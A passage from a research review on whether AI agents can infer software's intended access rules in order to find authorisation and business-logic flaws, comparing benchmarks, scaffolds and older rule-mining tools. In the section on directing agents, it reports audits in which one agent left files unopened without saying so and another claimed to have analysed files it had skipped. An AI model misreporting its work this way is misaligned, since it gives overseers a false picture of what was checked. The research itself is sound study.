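A product's name might help by reminding the model of the product's rules, of a particular flaw, or merely of how the product works. Copyparty, a file server, may be an example of the last. The agents found its flaw in 2 of 12 attempts without the name and in all 12 with it, which accounts for 10 of the 47 extra successes. In one of the successful attempts, Sonnet 4.6 recalled Copyparty's search interface before it found the flaw. Knowing that the interface exists is knowledge of how the product works, and gives little indication of who should be allowed to use it.

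Agents also often remembered old flaws. In 31.3% of the attempts with names, the agent explicitly drew on prior knowledge of the product, and in 24.2% that knowledge concerned vulnerabilities. These memories did not always help. Once Kimi K2.6 knew it was looking at Gitea, it recalled several published Gitea flaws and spent the whole attempt on them, without testing access to unpublished releases. Over the 20 flaws, 64 attempts changed from failure to success when the names returned and 17 changed from success to failure, though some of these changes must be due to chance.

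At least 23 of the 98 successes showed no explicit sign of prior knowledge. A model can use what it knows without writing it down, so in these cases the agent may still have got the rule from the name, or perhaps it would have succeeded without the name.

An earlier experiment with names in code found similarly mixed results. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, replaced the names of variables, functions and classes without changing the programs' behaviour. With the original names, GPT-4o recognised one program as the game Minesweeper. Without them, it described updates to a grid line by line and never mentioned a game. Its average score for summarising whole classes fell from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100, so it had evidently inferred a good deal about the programmers' intent from the names.

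But the models Le and colleagues tested also became worse at predicting what a program would output, which doesn't depend on names. On one set of programs, their first-try accuracy fell from 85.7% to 76.1%. Le and colleagues infer that familiar names prompt models to recall memorised patterns, though unfamiliar names may also just make code harder to follow, as they do for people. The models in this experiment are old, and AnonVul kept most of the words that describe an application's purpose, so the results don't carry over directly. They do make it more plausible that names both indicate what code is meant to do and trigger recall of memorised patterns.

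Telling a model the rule but not the product's name would separate the two. Anthropic has run trials in which the model is told which rule was broken. AnonVul's lower figure is probably the better guide for a company checking its own private software, because no model will have read about that software's rules or past flaws.

### More time and newer models

Because 20 minutes is a short time to understand an unfamiliar application, Yang and colleagues retested ten flaws that none of the six agents had found, allowing 60 minutes and $50 for each attempt. They also added two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 160 scheduled attempts, 8 succeeded, on three of the ten flaws.

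Five of those eight finished within the original limits, so the larger budget can't have made the difference in those cases. Some of the eight were probably lucky second tries, since four came from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, which had failed on the same flaws before. The other four came from GPT-5.6 Sol. Extra time often only prolonged an unproductive search. On n8n, a tool for automating workflows, GPT-5.6 Sol took 238 turns, tried 10,000 identifiers by brute force, and ran out of time without proposing a flaw.

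We would expect this if the agents didn't know the rule, because searching for longer doesn't help much when you don't know what you are looking for. But the trial used flaws that every agent had already failed on, so we can infer little from it about how much a larger budget would help on the other 122.

OpenAI's safeguards blocked all 20 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, another security benchmark, so it may well be much better at this work than the models that Yang and colleagues could measure. AnonVul's figures cover models only up to GPT-5.6 Sol and don't show whether Astra has the same weakness.

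In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Mythos Preview could reliably distinguish what code was meant to do from what it did, and had found many logic flaws in web applications. Its example was a login function, which the model understood should admit only authorised users even if the code let others in. Almost every application with a login has that rule, so the example doesn't show that the model could work out an unusual one. Anthropic gave no success rate, and it withheld the details of the web flaws because none of those it had reported had been fixed. It said it could not check reports of logic flaws as reliably as reports of memory corruption.

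### Low scores with other causes

Other benchmarks from 2026 show that agents can score just as badly when there is much less to infer. In *VulnGym*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the title and description of a published flaw and asked them to locate it in the code. On the 31 hardest advisories, where the path from outside the program to the flaw had at least nine steps, the best agent located 22.58%, almost the same as Opus 4.8's rate on AnonVul, even though the VulnGym agents had a description of the flaw. The comparison is loose, because VulnGym includes injection flaws and the team tested only open-weight models. The scoring was also strict, since an agent had to locate both ends of the path to within five lines.

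A model can also know the rule and misread the code. *Suspected Until Inspected* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind AnonVul, describes a business-intelligence program in which any user could delete another user's access token. The program checked whether the caller had permission before deleting a token, but it put the caller's own identity into the token's description, so the check always passed. When the researchers asked a language model to find authorisation flaws in this code, it reported none, and when they asked whether the deletion was restricted, it cited the faulty check.

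The model seems to have inferred that deletion should be restricted and concluded that it was. The team's tool, FLINT, addresses this by having the model propose which operations need protection and a conventional program verify each check the model cites. On 69 flaws with both a faulty and a repaired version, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the faulty versions, while the same model auditing the same code alone flagged 46.7%. Since the verifier can't infer intentions, most of that difference probably comes from better analysis of what the code does.

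The result hardest to reconcile with a general inability to infer rules comes from Armillotta, Romandini and colleagues (2026), in *Antaeus*. They collected 35 C and C++ projects, each with a known logic flaw. One was in libvirt, a program for managing virtual machines, and let users with read-only access change a setting. Nothing in the faulty function looks wrong, but comparable functions in libvirt reject read-only users, and a person who knew this would notice the missing check.

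When Opus 4.8 explored the projects freely, it found 7 of the 35 flaws in at least one of three runs. Armillotta and colleagues then had the model follow a fixed procedure. They gave it one function at a time, along with the code that function relied on and a summary of what the project was for, what it protected and whom it trusted. For each sensitive operation, the model had to write down the conditions under which the operation would be safe, then decide whether the code met them. Opus 4.8 found 20 flaws with this procedure. The older Opus 4.7 also found 20 with the procedure, compared with 5 without it.

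A finding counted only if the model's stated condition explained the known flaw, so the model produced the right rule in these 20 cases, but it also produced many wrong ones. With Opus 4.7, the procedure generated an average of 1,732 reports per run that matched no known flaw, compared with 410 when that model explored freely. Some of these may be real but unrecorded flaws, but Armillotta and colleagues observe that models tend to require the usual safeguards for a type of operation even where the project does not need them. Models may therefore be better at proposing plausible rules than at telling whether a particular project has adopted them.

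Armillotta and colleagues attribute the failures of free exploration to how the evidence reaches the model, not to the model's ability. They tried giving the exploring agents a ranked list of functions to inspect, without the rest of the procedure. With the list, Opus 4.7 found 13 flaws instead of 5, but Opus 4.8 found only 9 instead of 7.

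## The view that models can infer the rules but need direction

A ranked list gives a model some direction, but the model still chooses how far down the list to go. Armillotta and colleagues found that agents with the list seemed to examine more functions than agents without it, but still stopped searching early. Duarte and colleagues argue that a language model can already work out what each part of a web application should allow, and lacks only a procedure for getting through the whole application. Instead of leaving that choice to the model, their system, ABSENTIA, uses a scaffold, which is software that controls what the model reads, in what order, and what it must report. Of 30 known authorisation flaws, the same model found 3 without the scaffold and 19 with it.

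### How ABSENTIA directs a model

ABSENTIA works from source code alone and never runs the application. An agent first builds a profile of the application by looking through its directories and its list of outside libraries, and reports which web framework, databases and login system it uses. The agent must also report how the application decides who may see which records, which can depend on who owns the record, the user's role, or both.

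Next, ABSENTIA maps the routes. Each application declares routes in its own way, so two agents separately read the routing files and list the expressions that this application uses to declare a route, read a value from a request, query the database and identify the caller. In Indico, a program for organising conferences, the expression that identifies the caller is `session.user`. A conventional search then finds every occurrence of these expressions. ABSENTIA uses the results to compile a record of each route, which includes the location of its handler, the request values it reads, the checks that protect it and the database queries it triggers.

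Each route then goes to its own agent, which starts from that record and can follow the code into other files. The agent lists, in plain language, what the route must guarantee, such as that an invoice goes only to the account that owns it. For each guarantee, it finds the code that should enforce it, then tries to describe a request that breaks the guarantee but that the application would still accept. If it can, it files a report with the guarantee, the relevant lines of code, the request and the resulting harm. If it finds no such request for any guarantee, it files nothing.

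Duarte and colleagues call this step invariant falsification. In terms of the two relations from the invoice example, the agent writes down its own guess at permitted(u, r) without being told the rule, then searches for a user and a resource where serves(u, r) is true and the guess is false.

Finally, ABSENTIA looks for flaws that involve two routes. For example, an upload route may let users name the files it stores, which is harmless unless another route serves stored files to the public without checking what they are. Each agent notes such behaviour on its own route, and another agent examines pairs of routes whose notes point to the same source file. None of the 30 test flaws depends on two routes, so this stage contributes nothing to ABSENTIA's score.

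### Thirty flaws and their repairs

Duarte and colleagues took the 30 flaws from 25 open-source web applications and named the collection BAC-Bench, after broken access control. In half the flaws, the application lets a caller name a record without checking that the caller has a right to it, as in the invoice lookup. In another ten, an operation has no authorisation check at all. The applications have a median of 151,000 lines of server code.

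All 30 advisories came out in July 2025 or later. ABSENTIA runs on MiniMax-2.5, whose maker gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2025 for that family of models, though not for this exact one. Its training data therefore probably didn't include descriptions of these flaws.

Each flaw comes with two versions of the application, from before and after the developers repaired it. A tool earns ordinary credit if it reports the flaw in the faulty version, and paired credit only if it also does not report the flaw in the repaired version. Another language model judges whether a report describes the right flaw. A security researcher rechecked 85 of these judgements and agreed with 81.

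CodeQL and Semgrep, two conventional scanners that search code for prewritten patterns, found none of the 30 flaws, although Semgrep produced 6,398 reports on the faulty versions. ABSENTIA's score fell from 19 to 17 under paired credit because it still reported two flaws after the developers had fixed them.

### What direction contributes

To see which part of the scaffold mattered, Duarte and colleagues also ran a version in which every route had its own agent, which only had to name a type of weakness and give its reasons. It did not have to state a guarantee or construct a request. The last column is the share of reports that Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed after reading the code.

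| Method | Known flaws found | Reports per application | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected agent | 3 of 30 | 6 | 73.6% |
| One agent per route | 18 of 30 | 119 | 40.5% |
| One agent per route, with stated guarantees | 19 of 30 | 77 | 50.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement in recall came from visiting every route. The one extra flaw that ABSENTIA found by stating the rule could easily be luck. When Duarte and colleagues ran the full system five times on each of the eight smallest applications, it found two of the eight flaws in some runs and not in others. The agents seem to have inferred most of the rules they needed without having to state them.

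The undirected agent mostly failed by stopping early. It had 200 turns for each application and used an average of 59. In 24 of the 30 runs, it declared the audit finished, and in the other six it filled its context window, the text a model can take in at once. Since the applications have a median of 220 routes, it probably left most routes unread.

Other agents do the same, and their reports can hide it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) describes a security audit in which an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, never opened 25 of the 100 files and didn't mention this in its summary. In *Mixed-Initiative Mining of Root-Cause Analyses into Audit Priors for C/C++ Vulnerability Hunting* (2026), an agent auditing the image library libtiff claimed to have analysed all 34 files but had skipped some entirely.

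This habit has little to do with intent. In *PROBE* (2026), a study of bugs in general, coding agents found fewer than 1% of the bugs when they audited a whole repository at once, and the study's remedy was to have them review one group of files at a time. Some of agents' trouble with authorisation flaws may therefore come from working with large repositories. Duarte and colleagues didn't run their undirected agent on injection flaws, so we can't tell whether direction helps more with flaws that depend on intent than with other flaws.

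ABSENTIA also does far more work than the undirected agent. An application with 220 routes gets 220 agents, each with a fresh context window, and the median audit costs $44. Duarte and colleagues didn't test undirected agents with a similar budget, for example by restarting them many times, so some of the gain may come from repetition. A higher turn limit alone would probably not have helped an agent that left 140 turns unused, and extra time did little for the agents that Yang and colleagues retested on AnonVul.

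### Reading the right code and missing the flaw

ABSENTIA's map included the faulty route for 27 of the 30 flaws, but its agents still missed 8 of those. In each case, an agent had the right route, a record of the code behind it, and instructions to work out what the route should guarantee, so knowing where to look wasn't enough. The agent may have inferred the wrong rule, or inferred the right one and misread the code, but the results don't show which.

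Duarte and colleagues gave the same 27 routes to a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, which found 22 of the flaws. It missed one that MiniMax-2.5 had found, so it must have found four of the eight that MiniMax-2.5 missed. The gain is within the variation between runs, and Sonnet 5 may have seen some of the advisories in training. Even so, a model that finds 22 of 27 flaws can't be generally incapable of inferring such rules.

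General coding agents also do well when pointed to a single route. Yang and colleagues, who developed FLINT, gave Claude Code and Codex CLI a whole repository and asked about one route in it. Both agents ran on the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They flagged 92% and 97% of the faulty versions, and 12% and 23% of the repaired ones. The same model had flagged fewer than half of the faulty versions when it saw only an extract of the code, so access to the whole repository probably helped.

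These rates overstate how well the agents did, because any report inside the route counted. On 41 other flaws, the FLINT team also checked whether the report pointed to a line within five lines of the operation that an attacker could abuse. The agents flagged 34 and 40 of the 41 routes but passed this stricter test on only 21 and 23.

*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) found something similar when agents reviewed proposed changes to code. In about 68% of the misses, the agent had reported a problem in a file that contained the cause, but a judge rejected its explanation of what was wrong. The agents caught 69.6% of flaws whose cause lay in one file and 38.5% of those that spanned five or more. In the audit where GPT-5.6-terra left 25 files unopened, the agent had read every file that contained a planted flaw but still missed two of the four.

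In the experiments by Armillotta and colleagues, the model needed information about the project as well as the function. Opus 4.7 found 20 of the 35 flaws under the full procedure, 11 when only the project summary was left out, and 9 when it examined each selected function by itself. A model had written that summary from the repository's own files, so the information was available to an agent. Codex with GPT-5.4 found none of the 35 flaws, even with the ranked list, while GPT-5.4 under the full procedure found 14. This is good evidence for the direction view, as long as "direction" includes telling the model what background to collect before it looks for flaws.

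Repairing a flaw tests the model's grasp of the rule after someone has pointed out the problem. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs*, gave models and agents descriptions of 46 authorisation flaws and asked them to write repairs. (Their benchmark is also called BAC-Bench but is a different one.) Of the 2,735 repairs that the team could apply and build, 6% put a check in the wrong place, while 23% got the policy at least partly wrong, for example by locking out people who had a right to the data. When the models could open any file in the repository, the share with policy errors fell from 32% to 18%. Much of the missing evidence was evidently elsewhere in the code, but policy errors were still the most common kind when models had access to it.

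### Rules that are too strict

High recall can make a model look better at inferring rules than it is. Suppose a model treats every record as readable only by its owner. It will find the flaw in the billing service, but it will also report one in the accounts office, where everyone may read everything. Its guess at permitted(u, r) is too strict there, whereas a guess that is too lenient leads to missed flaws. A model could therefore go from missing flaws to raising false alarms by making its guess stricter, without inferring any of the application's particular rules.

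Paired credit does little to prevent this. The repaired version contains the ownership check, so even a model that flags every route without one will not flag the repaired route. To expose the model's mistake, BAC-Bench would need to include routes that the developers left open on purpose and give credit for not flagging them.

ABSENTIA's results fit this worry. Directing agents to go route by route raised the number of reports from 6 to 119 per application, or about two for every five routes, but the confirmed share fell from 73.6% to 40.5%. If those rates hold for all the reports, the undirected agent filed about four sound reports and two unsound ones per application, while the directed agents filed about 48 sound and 71 unsound.

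Making the agents state each guarantee cut the number of reports to 77 and raised the confirmed share to 50.8%, but that share depends on Opus 4.8's verdicts. A security reviewer rechecked 100 reports without seeing those verdicts. The reviewer and Opus 4.8 both classified 73 of these as claims about authorisation. Among the 73, the reviewer confirmed 42% of those from the full system and 43% of those from the version without stated guarantees, while Opus 4.8 had confirmed 50% and 43% respectively.

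With only 73 reports, chance could hide a real difference of ten points. But if the reviewer's rates are right, stating the rule made the agents report less without making them better at telling real flaws from false ones. The reports ABSENTIA dropped would then have been about as likely to be sound as the ones it kept, although it did no worse on the known flaws.

Neither Opus 4.8 nor the reviewer asked the developers what they wanted, and Duarte and colleagues have not sent these reports to the projects' maintainers. A report counts as "confirmed" if the code seems to support it, so the developers might still reply that the route works as they intended. The share of reports they would accept could be lower than 42%.

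### False alarms from misread code

Some false alarms come from errors about what the code does, not what it is supposed to do. A model may have the rule right but overlook the check that enforces it, and so be wrong about serves(u, r) rather than permitted(u, r).

Overlooked checks seem to have been a common cause of false alarms with the models of 2025. Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) tested coding agents on 11 open-source Python web applications, using a simple prompt and no scaffold. Its follow-up, *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025), covers flaws like the invoice lookup. Semgrep's researchers confirmed 15 reports of such flaws and rejected 93. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, was right in 13 of 59 reports, and Codex, running GPT-5-Codex, in 2 of 44. Semgrep sells tools for finding such flaws, so it has an interest in showing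 that agents do poorly without extra tools.

Semgrep sorted the reports by where the application checks access. When the application had no check, or kept it within one function or file, 14 of Claude Code's 22 reports were right. When the check was spread over several files or ran automatically inside a framework, all 37 of its reports were wrong. (The breakdown contains one more real flaw than Semgrep's total for Claude Code.) In a typical false alarm, a handler fetched a project without any visible check, but a function it called rejected everyone except the project's owner. The model was right that only the owner should have access, but it missed that the code already enforced this.

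Semgrep also saw agents misjudge intent by reporting data that was public on purpose, such as user profiles, as a flaw, but it doesn't say how often this happened. The prompt may have made this mistake more likely, because it told the agents that someone had already reported several such flaws in the code.

ABSENTIA's more recent results on injection flaws indicate how much misreading matters. The rule against injection is the same in every application, so an agent that raises a false alarm about injection has usually misread the code. On a set of artificial Python programs, ABSENTIA with MiniMax-2.5 flagged 42% of the safe cases. With Sonnet 5, it flagged only 14% and also found more of the real flaws. Many of MiniMax-2.5's false alarms about authorisation probably come from misreading too. Duarte and colleagues didn't measure Sonnet 5's false-alarm rate for authorisation. If that rate were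 much higher than 14%, the likely reason would be ignorance of what the code is supposed to do.

FLINT still raises some false alarms after a conventional program has verified the checks that a model cites. Yang and colleagues read the 24 reports that FLINT ranked highest across five whole applications and judged that 9 were not flaws. Five of the nine described behaviour that was there by design, one concerned a route documented as public, and two were based on a permission that the application doesn't require. So eight of the nine were mistakes about what the developers wanted. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that as tools get better at reading code, a larger share of the remaining false alarms will be about intent.

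GitHub's Security Lab tries to prevent such mistakes by having a model record what each component is for and what its ordinary users can do before it judges any suspected flaw. Over about 40 repositories, the model suggested 1,003 possible problems of all kinds and kept 139 after a closer audit. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 91, then rejected 20 as false and 52 as too minor to matter, and accepted 19. In one case, the model found that a user with read-only access could duplicate a document, but dismissed the problem because the same user could copy and paste the text, which is a sensible reading of what the restriction was for.

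GitHub concludes that models are particularly good at finding logic bugs, partly because the model accepted 6 of its 24 suggestions about business logic (25%), the highest rate for any category. This is weak evidence because the sample is small and the model was judging its own suggestions. GitHub also didn't try the audit without the record of intended use, or count the flaws the audit missed.

Newer models haven't removed the trade-off between missed flaws and false alarms. Semgrep (2026) compared its current product, which uses conventional analysis to select code for a model to judge, with Anthropic's Claude Security, running Mythos. On four repositories, Semgrep's product found 59.9% of the known flaws with a precision of 57.5%, while Claude Security found 13.9% with a precision of 80.1%. Semgrep was testing its own product and doesn't explain how it chose the flaws, but ABSENTIA's results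 show the same pattern, with the undirected agent finding little and usually being right. Agents that search freely may report mainly the flaws where the rule is obvious, while a directed agent also has to judge many routes where the rule is unclear.

The code itself contains some evidence that the developers left a route open on purpose. Armillotta and colleagues compare each suspected flaw with similar operations in the same project. If many of those operations lack the same safeguard, they drop the suspected flaw, assuming the project doesn't require that safeguard. With Opus 4.7, this removed a quarter of the false reports without losing any known flaws. However, the method would also hide a mistake that the developers had made everywhere.

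## How tools and models recover rules from existing code

Armillotta and colleagues compare similar operations in a project to remove false alarms, but such comparison is also an old way to find flaws. Since about 2001, researchers have built tools that recover unwritten rules from a program without knowing what the program is for. These tools are a good test of the view that the intended rule is not in the code, because they use little information besides the code.

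### Rare exceptions as likely bugs

In *Bugs as Deviant Behavior* (2001), Engler, Chen and colleagues looked for bugs in Linux and OpenBSD, two operating systems whose developers had written down few of their rules. They found that the biggest obstacle was knowing which rules to check. They addressed this by treating the code as evidence of what its programmers believed.

Some of these beliefs are certain. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. A null pointer holds none, and a program that follows a null pointer usually crashes. If one line of code follows a pointer and a later line tests it for null, the programmer must have believed at the first line that it wasn't null and at the second that it could be. One of those beliefs is wrong, and a tool can report the contradiction without determining which. A search for such contradictions found 102 bugs in one version of Linux,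 with four false alarms.

Other beliefs are only likely. If one function call usually comes before another, the programmers may think the two have to go together, or it may be a coincidence. Engler and colleagues start by assuming that every candidate rule of a given form holds, such as "security check Y protects operation X", and count how often the code follows each one. They then rank the exceptions with the statistic

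z = (e/n − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

where n is the number of places where the rule could apply, e is the number that follow it, and p₀ is an expected share, usually 0.9. So z is the number of standard errors by which the observed share exceeds 90%, and above that level it rises with both the share and the number of examples. If 20 of the billing service's 21 invoice routes check the owner, z is 0.8. If 999 of 1,000 places follow a rule, z is 10.4, and the one exception comes much higher on the list.

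The team read the reports from the top of the list and stopped when too many were false. For the rule that callers must check whether a particular function has failed, they counted 195 bugs and 37 false alarms across the two systems. These counts don't show how accurate the rest of the list was. The team sent almost all the bugs they found to the systems' main developers, who agreed that the code was wrong in many cases and fixed it. However, although which functions can fail is specific to Linux, most of these rules guard against crashes and corrupted memory, which its developers obviously don't want.

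The method depends on an assumption that Engler and colleagues state openly: "Programmers are usually right." They normally discard a candidate rule that code breaks more often than it follows.

### Rules learned from running programs

*Mining Specifications* (Ammons, Bodík and Larus, 2002) learned rules from records of which functions a program called as it ran, in what order and with what values. A program may fail to close a network connection on a path it rarely takes. The source code contains that path alongside the correct ones, but most runs never reach it, so the records contain fewer mistakes than the code.

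Ammons and colleagues also explain why a tool has to assume something about which runs are correct. If nobody labels the runs, any set of them is compatible with any rule, so the tool has no basis for choosing one. Even if every run is correct, a finite set of runs fits both a rule that allows only those runs and a broader rule that allows others. Kripke described the same gap between code and intent. Ammons and colleagues deal with it by assuming that common behaviour is usually correct, which a later page about the project, *Specification Mining*, compares to taking a vote.

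They tested the method on a rule from the manual for X11, a system for displaying windows. When a user selects text to copy, the program that claims the selection has to pass on the time of the event that prompted it. The tool could not learn this rule from all the programs' runs together, because several programs broke it. An expert then added the programs one at a time, leaving out those that broke the rule, and the tool learned a rule that closely matched the one in the manual.

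Comparing the result with a written rule is a stronger test than asking researchers whether it looks right. But the expert had to decide which runs the tool should learn from, and that already requires some idea of what the programs should do. Five of the 16 programs broke the rule. Two had bugs, and the other three were using the selection mechanism for their own communication protocol, which was not an error.

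*The Daikon system for dynamic detection of likely invariants* (Ernst, Perkins and colleagues, 2007) describes Daikon, a tool that looks for rules about values, such as that x is never zero or always lies between two limits. Daikon tests many candidate rules against the values it records while a program runs. It reports those that it has tested enough without finding a counterexample (Ernst, 2001). Because one counterexample rules out a candidate, Daikon will miss a rule that the program broke even once during the recorded runs. It will also report coincidences if the runs are too alike to rule them out.

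Felmetsger, Cavedon and colleagues, in *Toward Automated Detection of Logic Vulnerabilities in Web Applications* (2010), used Daikon to look for business-logic flaws. They wrote scripts that behave like ordinary users, following the links on each page and filling in forms sensibly, because people mostly use an application in the way its developers intended. For one administrator's page in JspCart, an online shop, Daikon produced three candidate rules:

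- Somebody has logged in.
- That person is an administrator.
- That person's username is admin@jspcart.com.

The third only describes the account the scripts used. Daikon produced 34,286 candidates for JspCart, so Felmetsger and colleagues needed a way to pick out the ones the developers had intended. Their tool, Waler, explores possible sequences of page requests. It keeps a candidate if the code enforces it on at least one route to a given point in the program, and reports a flaw if another route to that point avoids the check.

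In JspCart, the menu that links to the shop's settings page checks that the user is an administrator, but the page itself checks only that somebody has logged in. A customer who types the page's address can therefore change the settings. Four of the 45 administrator pages had this flaw. Counting alone would hardly have made them stand out, since 41 correct pages out of 45 gives a z-score of only 0.25.

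Waler always keeps a rule that something stored about the logged-in user equals something in a database query, even if the code never enforces it. One such rule is that users change only their own profiles. The invoice lookup breaks a rule of this kind. Ordinary use could also distinguish the billing service from the accounts office, because people in the office would open each other's invoices and Daikon would then discard the rule. However, the researchers write the scripts that define ordinary use, so some of the intent that Waler recovers may be their own guess.

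In four real applications, Waler raised 35 alerts, which the team judged to be 30 flaws, two harmless bugs and three false alarms. (The paper's text gives 29 flaws, but the counts for each application add up to 30.) Waler found 18 more flaws in eight message boards that students wrote for a class. The students had received a description of the program with security rules, so there was a written standard for those flaws.

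Waler raised no alerts on JaCoB, another message board, although JaCoB ignores the password when people log in and publishes its users' private details. Felmetsger and colleagues explain that the code was consistent with the rules Waler could infer from its behaviour. A person would notice the password problem at once, because people know what passwords are for.

### Combining the code with prior expectations

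The missing ingredient in the JaCoB case is some idea of what developers usually want. Bayes' rule combines this with the evidence from the code:

P(intent | code) ∝ P(code | intent) × P(intent)

P(intent | code) is the probability that the developers had a particular intention, given the code they wrote. P(code | intent) is how likely developers with that intention are to write this code, and P(intent) is how common the intention is among similar applications. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we multiply these last two for each possible intention and scale the results to add up to 1.

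Suppose one route in an application lacks the owner check that similar routes have. Suppose also that developers want 10% of routes like this one to be public and never add the check to those, but forget it on 2% of the routes that need it. Among 1,000 such routes, 900 should be private, and 18 of those lack the check by mistake. The 100 public routes lack it on purpose. A missing check is therefore a bug in 18 of 118 cases, or about 15%.

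Now suppose developers want only 1% of such routes to be public. Of 1,000 routes, 10 lack the check on purpose and about 20 of the other 990 lack it by mistake, so a missing check is now a bug about 66% of the time. The code and the developers' error rate are the same in both cases. A reviewer can tell which case applies only by knowing the domain, for example that the route returns invoices and not product photographs.

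Engler and colleagues' statistic does not account for this difference. It uses the same expected share of 90% for every candidate rule, so if 20 of 21 routes check the owner, the route that doesn't gets the same score whether the routes return invoices or photographs.

Kremenek, Twohey and colleagues (2006), in *From Uncertainty to Belief*, added prior expectations to this kind of tool. They wanted to infer which functions in C programs give their caller a resource that must later be released, such as an open file, and which functions release it. In one example, a program makes three calls to open a file, read from it and close it. The tool isn't told what any of the three functions does, so there are eight possible combinations of roles.

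The tool gives a weight of 0.9 to each combination of roles under which the code would be correct and 0.1 to each under which it would have a bug, then multiplies that weight by the prior weights for the roles. The correct combination is the most probable, at 48%, followed at 28% by the combination in which none of the three functions hands over or releases anything. The code would be correct under both, so their probabilities differ only because of the prior weights.

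Kremenek and colleagues report that 80–90% of the roles their method inferred were accurate across five codebases, including the Linux kernel. Accuracy was often close to perfect for functions called as few as five times. These results show that existing code can contain enough evidence to recover rules that nobody supplied. But people had chosen the type of rule in advance, and a business-logic flaw may break a type of rule that nobody thought of.

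### What language models add

The older tools made some use of names. Engler and colleagues prioritized pairs of functions with names such as "lock" and "unlock", and Kremenek and colleagues treated "alloc" in a name as a sign that the function hands over a resource. Both teams had to list the useful words themselves. A language model can use almost any name or comment without such a list.

A name also counts as evidence in the formula. Suppose the unchecked route is called `my_invoice`, and developers are ten times as likely to use such a name for a private route as for a public one. If 10% of such routes are public, the odds that the omission is a bug rise from 18:100 to 180:100, which raises the probability from 15% to 64%. A single comment could have a similar effect, whereas a statistical tool usually needs many examples of the same pattern.

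Models also encode a lot of information about what similar software does, which provides a rough estimate of P(intent). Restoring product names on AnonVul nearly doubled the agents' success rate, perhaps partly for this reason. The guarantees that ABSENTIA's agents write for each route must draw on similar information. Models don't carry out the calculation explicitly, and they may weigh the evidence badly.

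*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe et al., 2025) tested how well a model can infer rules for ordinary Python libraries. In property-based testing, a developer states a property that should hold for every input, and a program generates inputs to look for a counterexample. The difficult part is thinking of good properties. The paper's agent, running Claude Opus 4.1, proposed properties from each library's code, names and documentation, wrote and ran the tests, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. Its instructions were to test only properties that the code claims to have.

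The agent wrote 984 bug reports on 100 packages. The team removed the fifth that Opus 4.1 had scored lowest, and two of the researchers separately reviewed 50 of the rest, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that 56% described valid bugs and that 32% were both valid and worth reporting to the maintainers. Because the sample was small, the true share of valid reports among those that passed the filter could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The share among all 984 is probably lower, because the filter removed the lowest-scored reports.

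The two reviewers, who both work on software testing, often disagreed about whether a report described a bug worth reporting before they discussed it. Their kappa, a measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.31, even though each report stated the property and explained why the behaviour was wrong. Some of the model's errors may therefore come from questions that are hard for anybody who didn't write the library.

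Opus 4.1 could identify, to some extent, which of its reports were valid. The researchers wrote a new scoring guide and had the model apply it to every report. They judged 18 of the 21 reports that received full marks to be valid. They also reported five bugs to maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in NumPy, a numerical library, where a function that should produce only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

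Another of the five concerned a function that calculates the date of Easter. The agent had inferred that Easter should fall on a Sunday, but for the Julian calendar the function sometimes returned another day. The maintainers replied that this was intended because the calendars differ, though they agreed that it was confusing. In a similar case, the agent expected a class called `LookupDict` to behave like Python's standard dictionary. The class's name and its inheritance from that dictionary were evidence that this was intended, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't.

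The bugs that maintainers fixed violated rules that almost anyone would accept, such as that splitting a dictionary into pieces shouldn't lose any of its entries. These bugs show that a model can connect a general expectation to a particular function, but they are little evidence of whether it can infer a rule specific to one business.

### Rules from other applications and from the model's own assumptions

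Another approach is to take the rules from other applications of the same kind. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this in *LogicScan* for smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. From 817,772 contracts, they kept the 43,749 in the top fifth for both age and number of transactions, because these had probably been tested the most. They grouped the contracts by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault".

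A language model then writes down each public function's preconditions, the conditions that must hold before the function acts. In formal verification, a function's preconditions and postconditions together form its contract. Lahiri's models inferred the postconditions from plain-English descriptions. To check a new smart contract, LogicScan finds functions that do similar things, takes a vote on which preconditions they share, and has a model look for any that the new smart contract lacks.

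Gao and colleagues illustrate the idea with Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million to an attack in March 2023. One function let borrowers donate part of their collateral to Euler's reserves. It checked that they had enough to donate, but not that the remaining collateral would still cover their debts. An attacker could use the function to force the sale of an account's collateral, then buy that collateral cheaply. Another lending contract makes the missing check before a withdrawal. Applying the same rule to Euler requires recognising that withdrawals and donations both reduce the collateral behind a loan. A language model can recognise this even though the two functions have different names and purposes.

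LogicScan detected 94.3% of the vulnerable cases in DeFiHacks, one of the team's benchmarks, and had a false-positive rate of 7.1% on large, established contracts. Its overall F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 85.2%. These figures measure how well LogicScan detects flaws, so they are only indirect evidence that the rules it mined are the ones each contract's developers wanted. Lending services may also be an unusually easy case, because they do similar things and nearly all are meant to keep loans covered. Companies' internal applications probably vary more, and outsiders can't read most of their code.

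When a model judges code to be safe, it relies on assumptions about the program that it rarely writes down in a form anyone can check. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) requires its agent to write each assumption into the code as an assertion. A fuzzer then searches for inputs that make the assertions fail. If it finds one, either the program has a flaw or the assumption was wrong, and the agent has to work out which.

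Their example is Little CMS, a library that converts colours between formats. An agent reading the code could easily conclude that an image's pixel format and its colour space always have the same number of channels, because the code seems to compare them. But one setting skips the comparison, so a malicious file can specify 13 channels for one and a single channel for the other. The program later reads past the end of a four-byte buffer. If the assumption is written as an assertion, the fuzzer can detect the mismatch as soon as it arises, before the out-of-bounds read.

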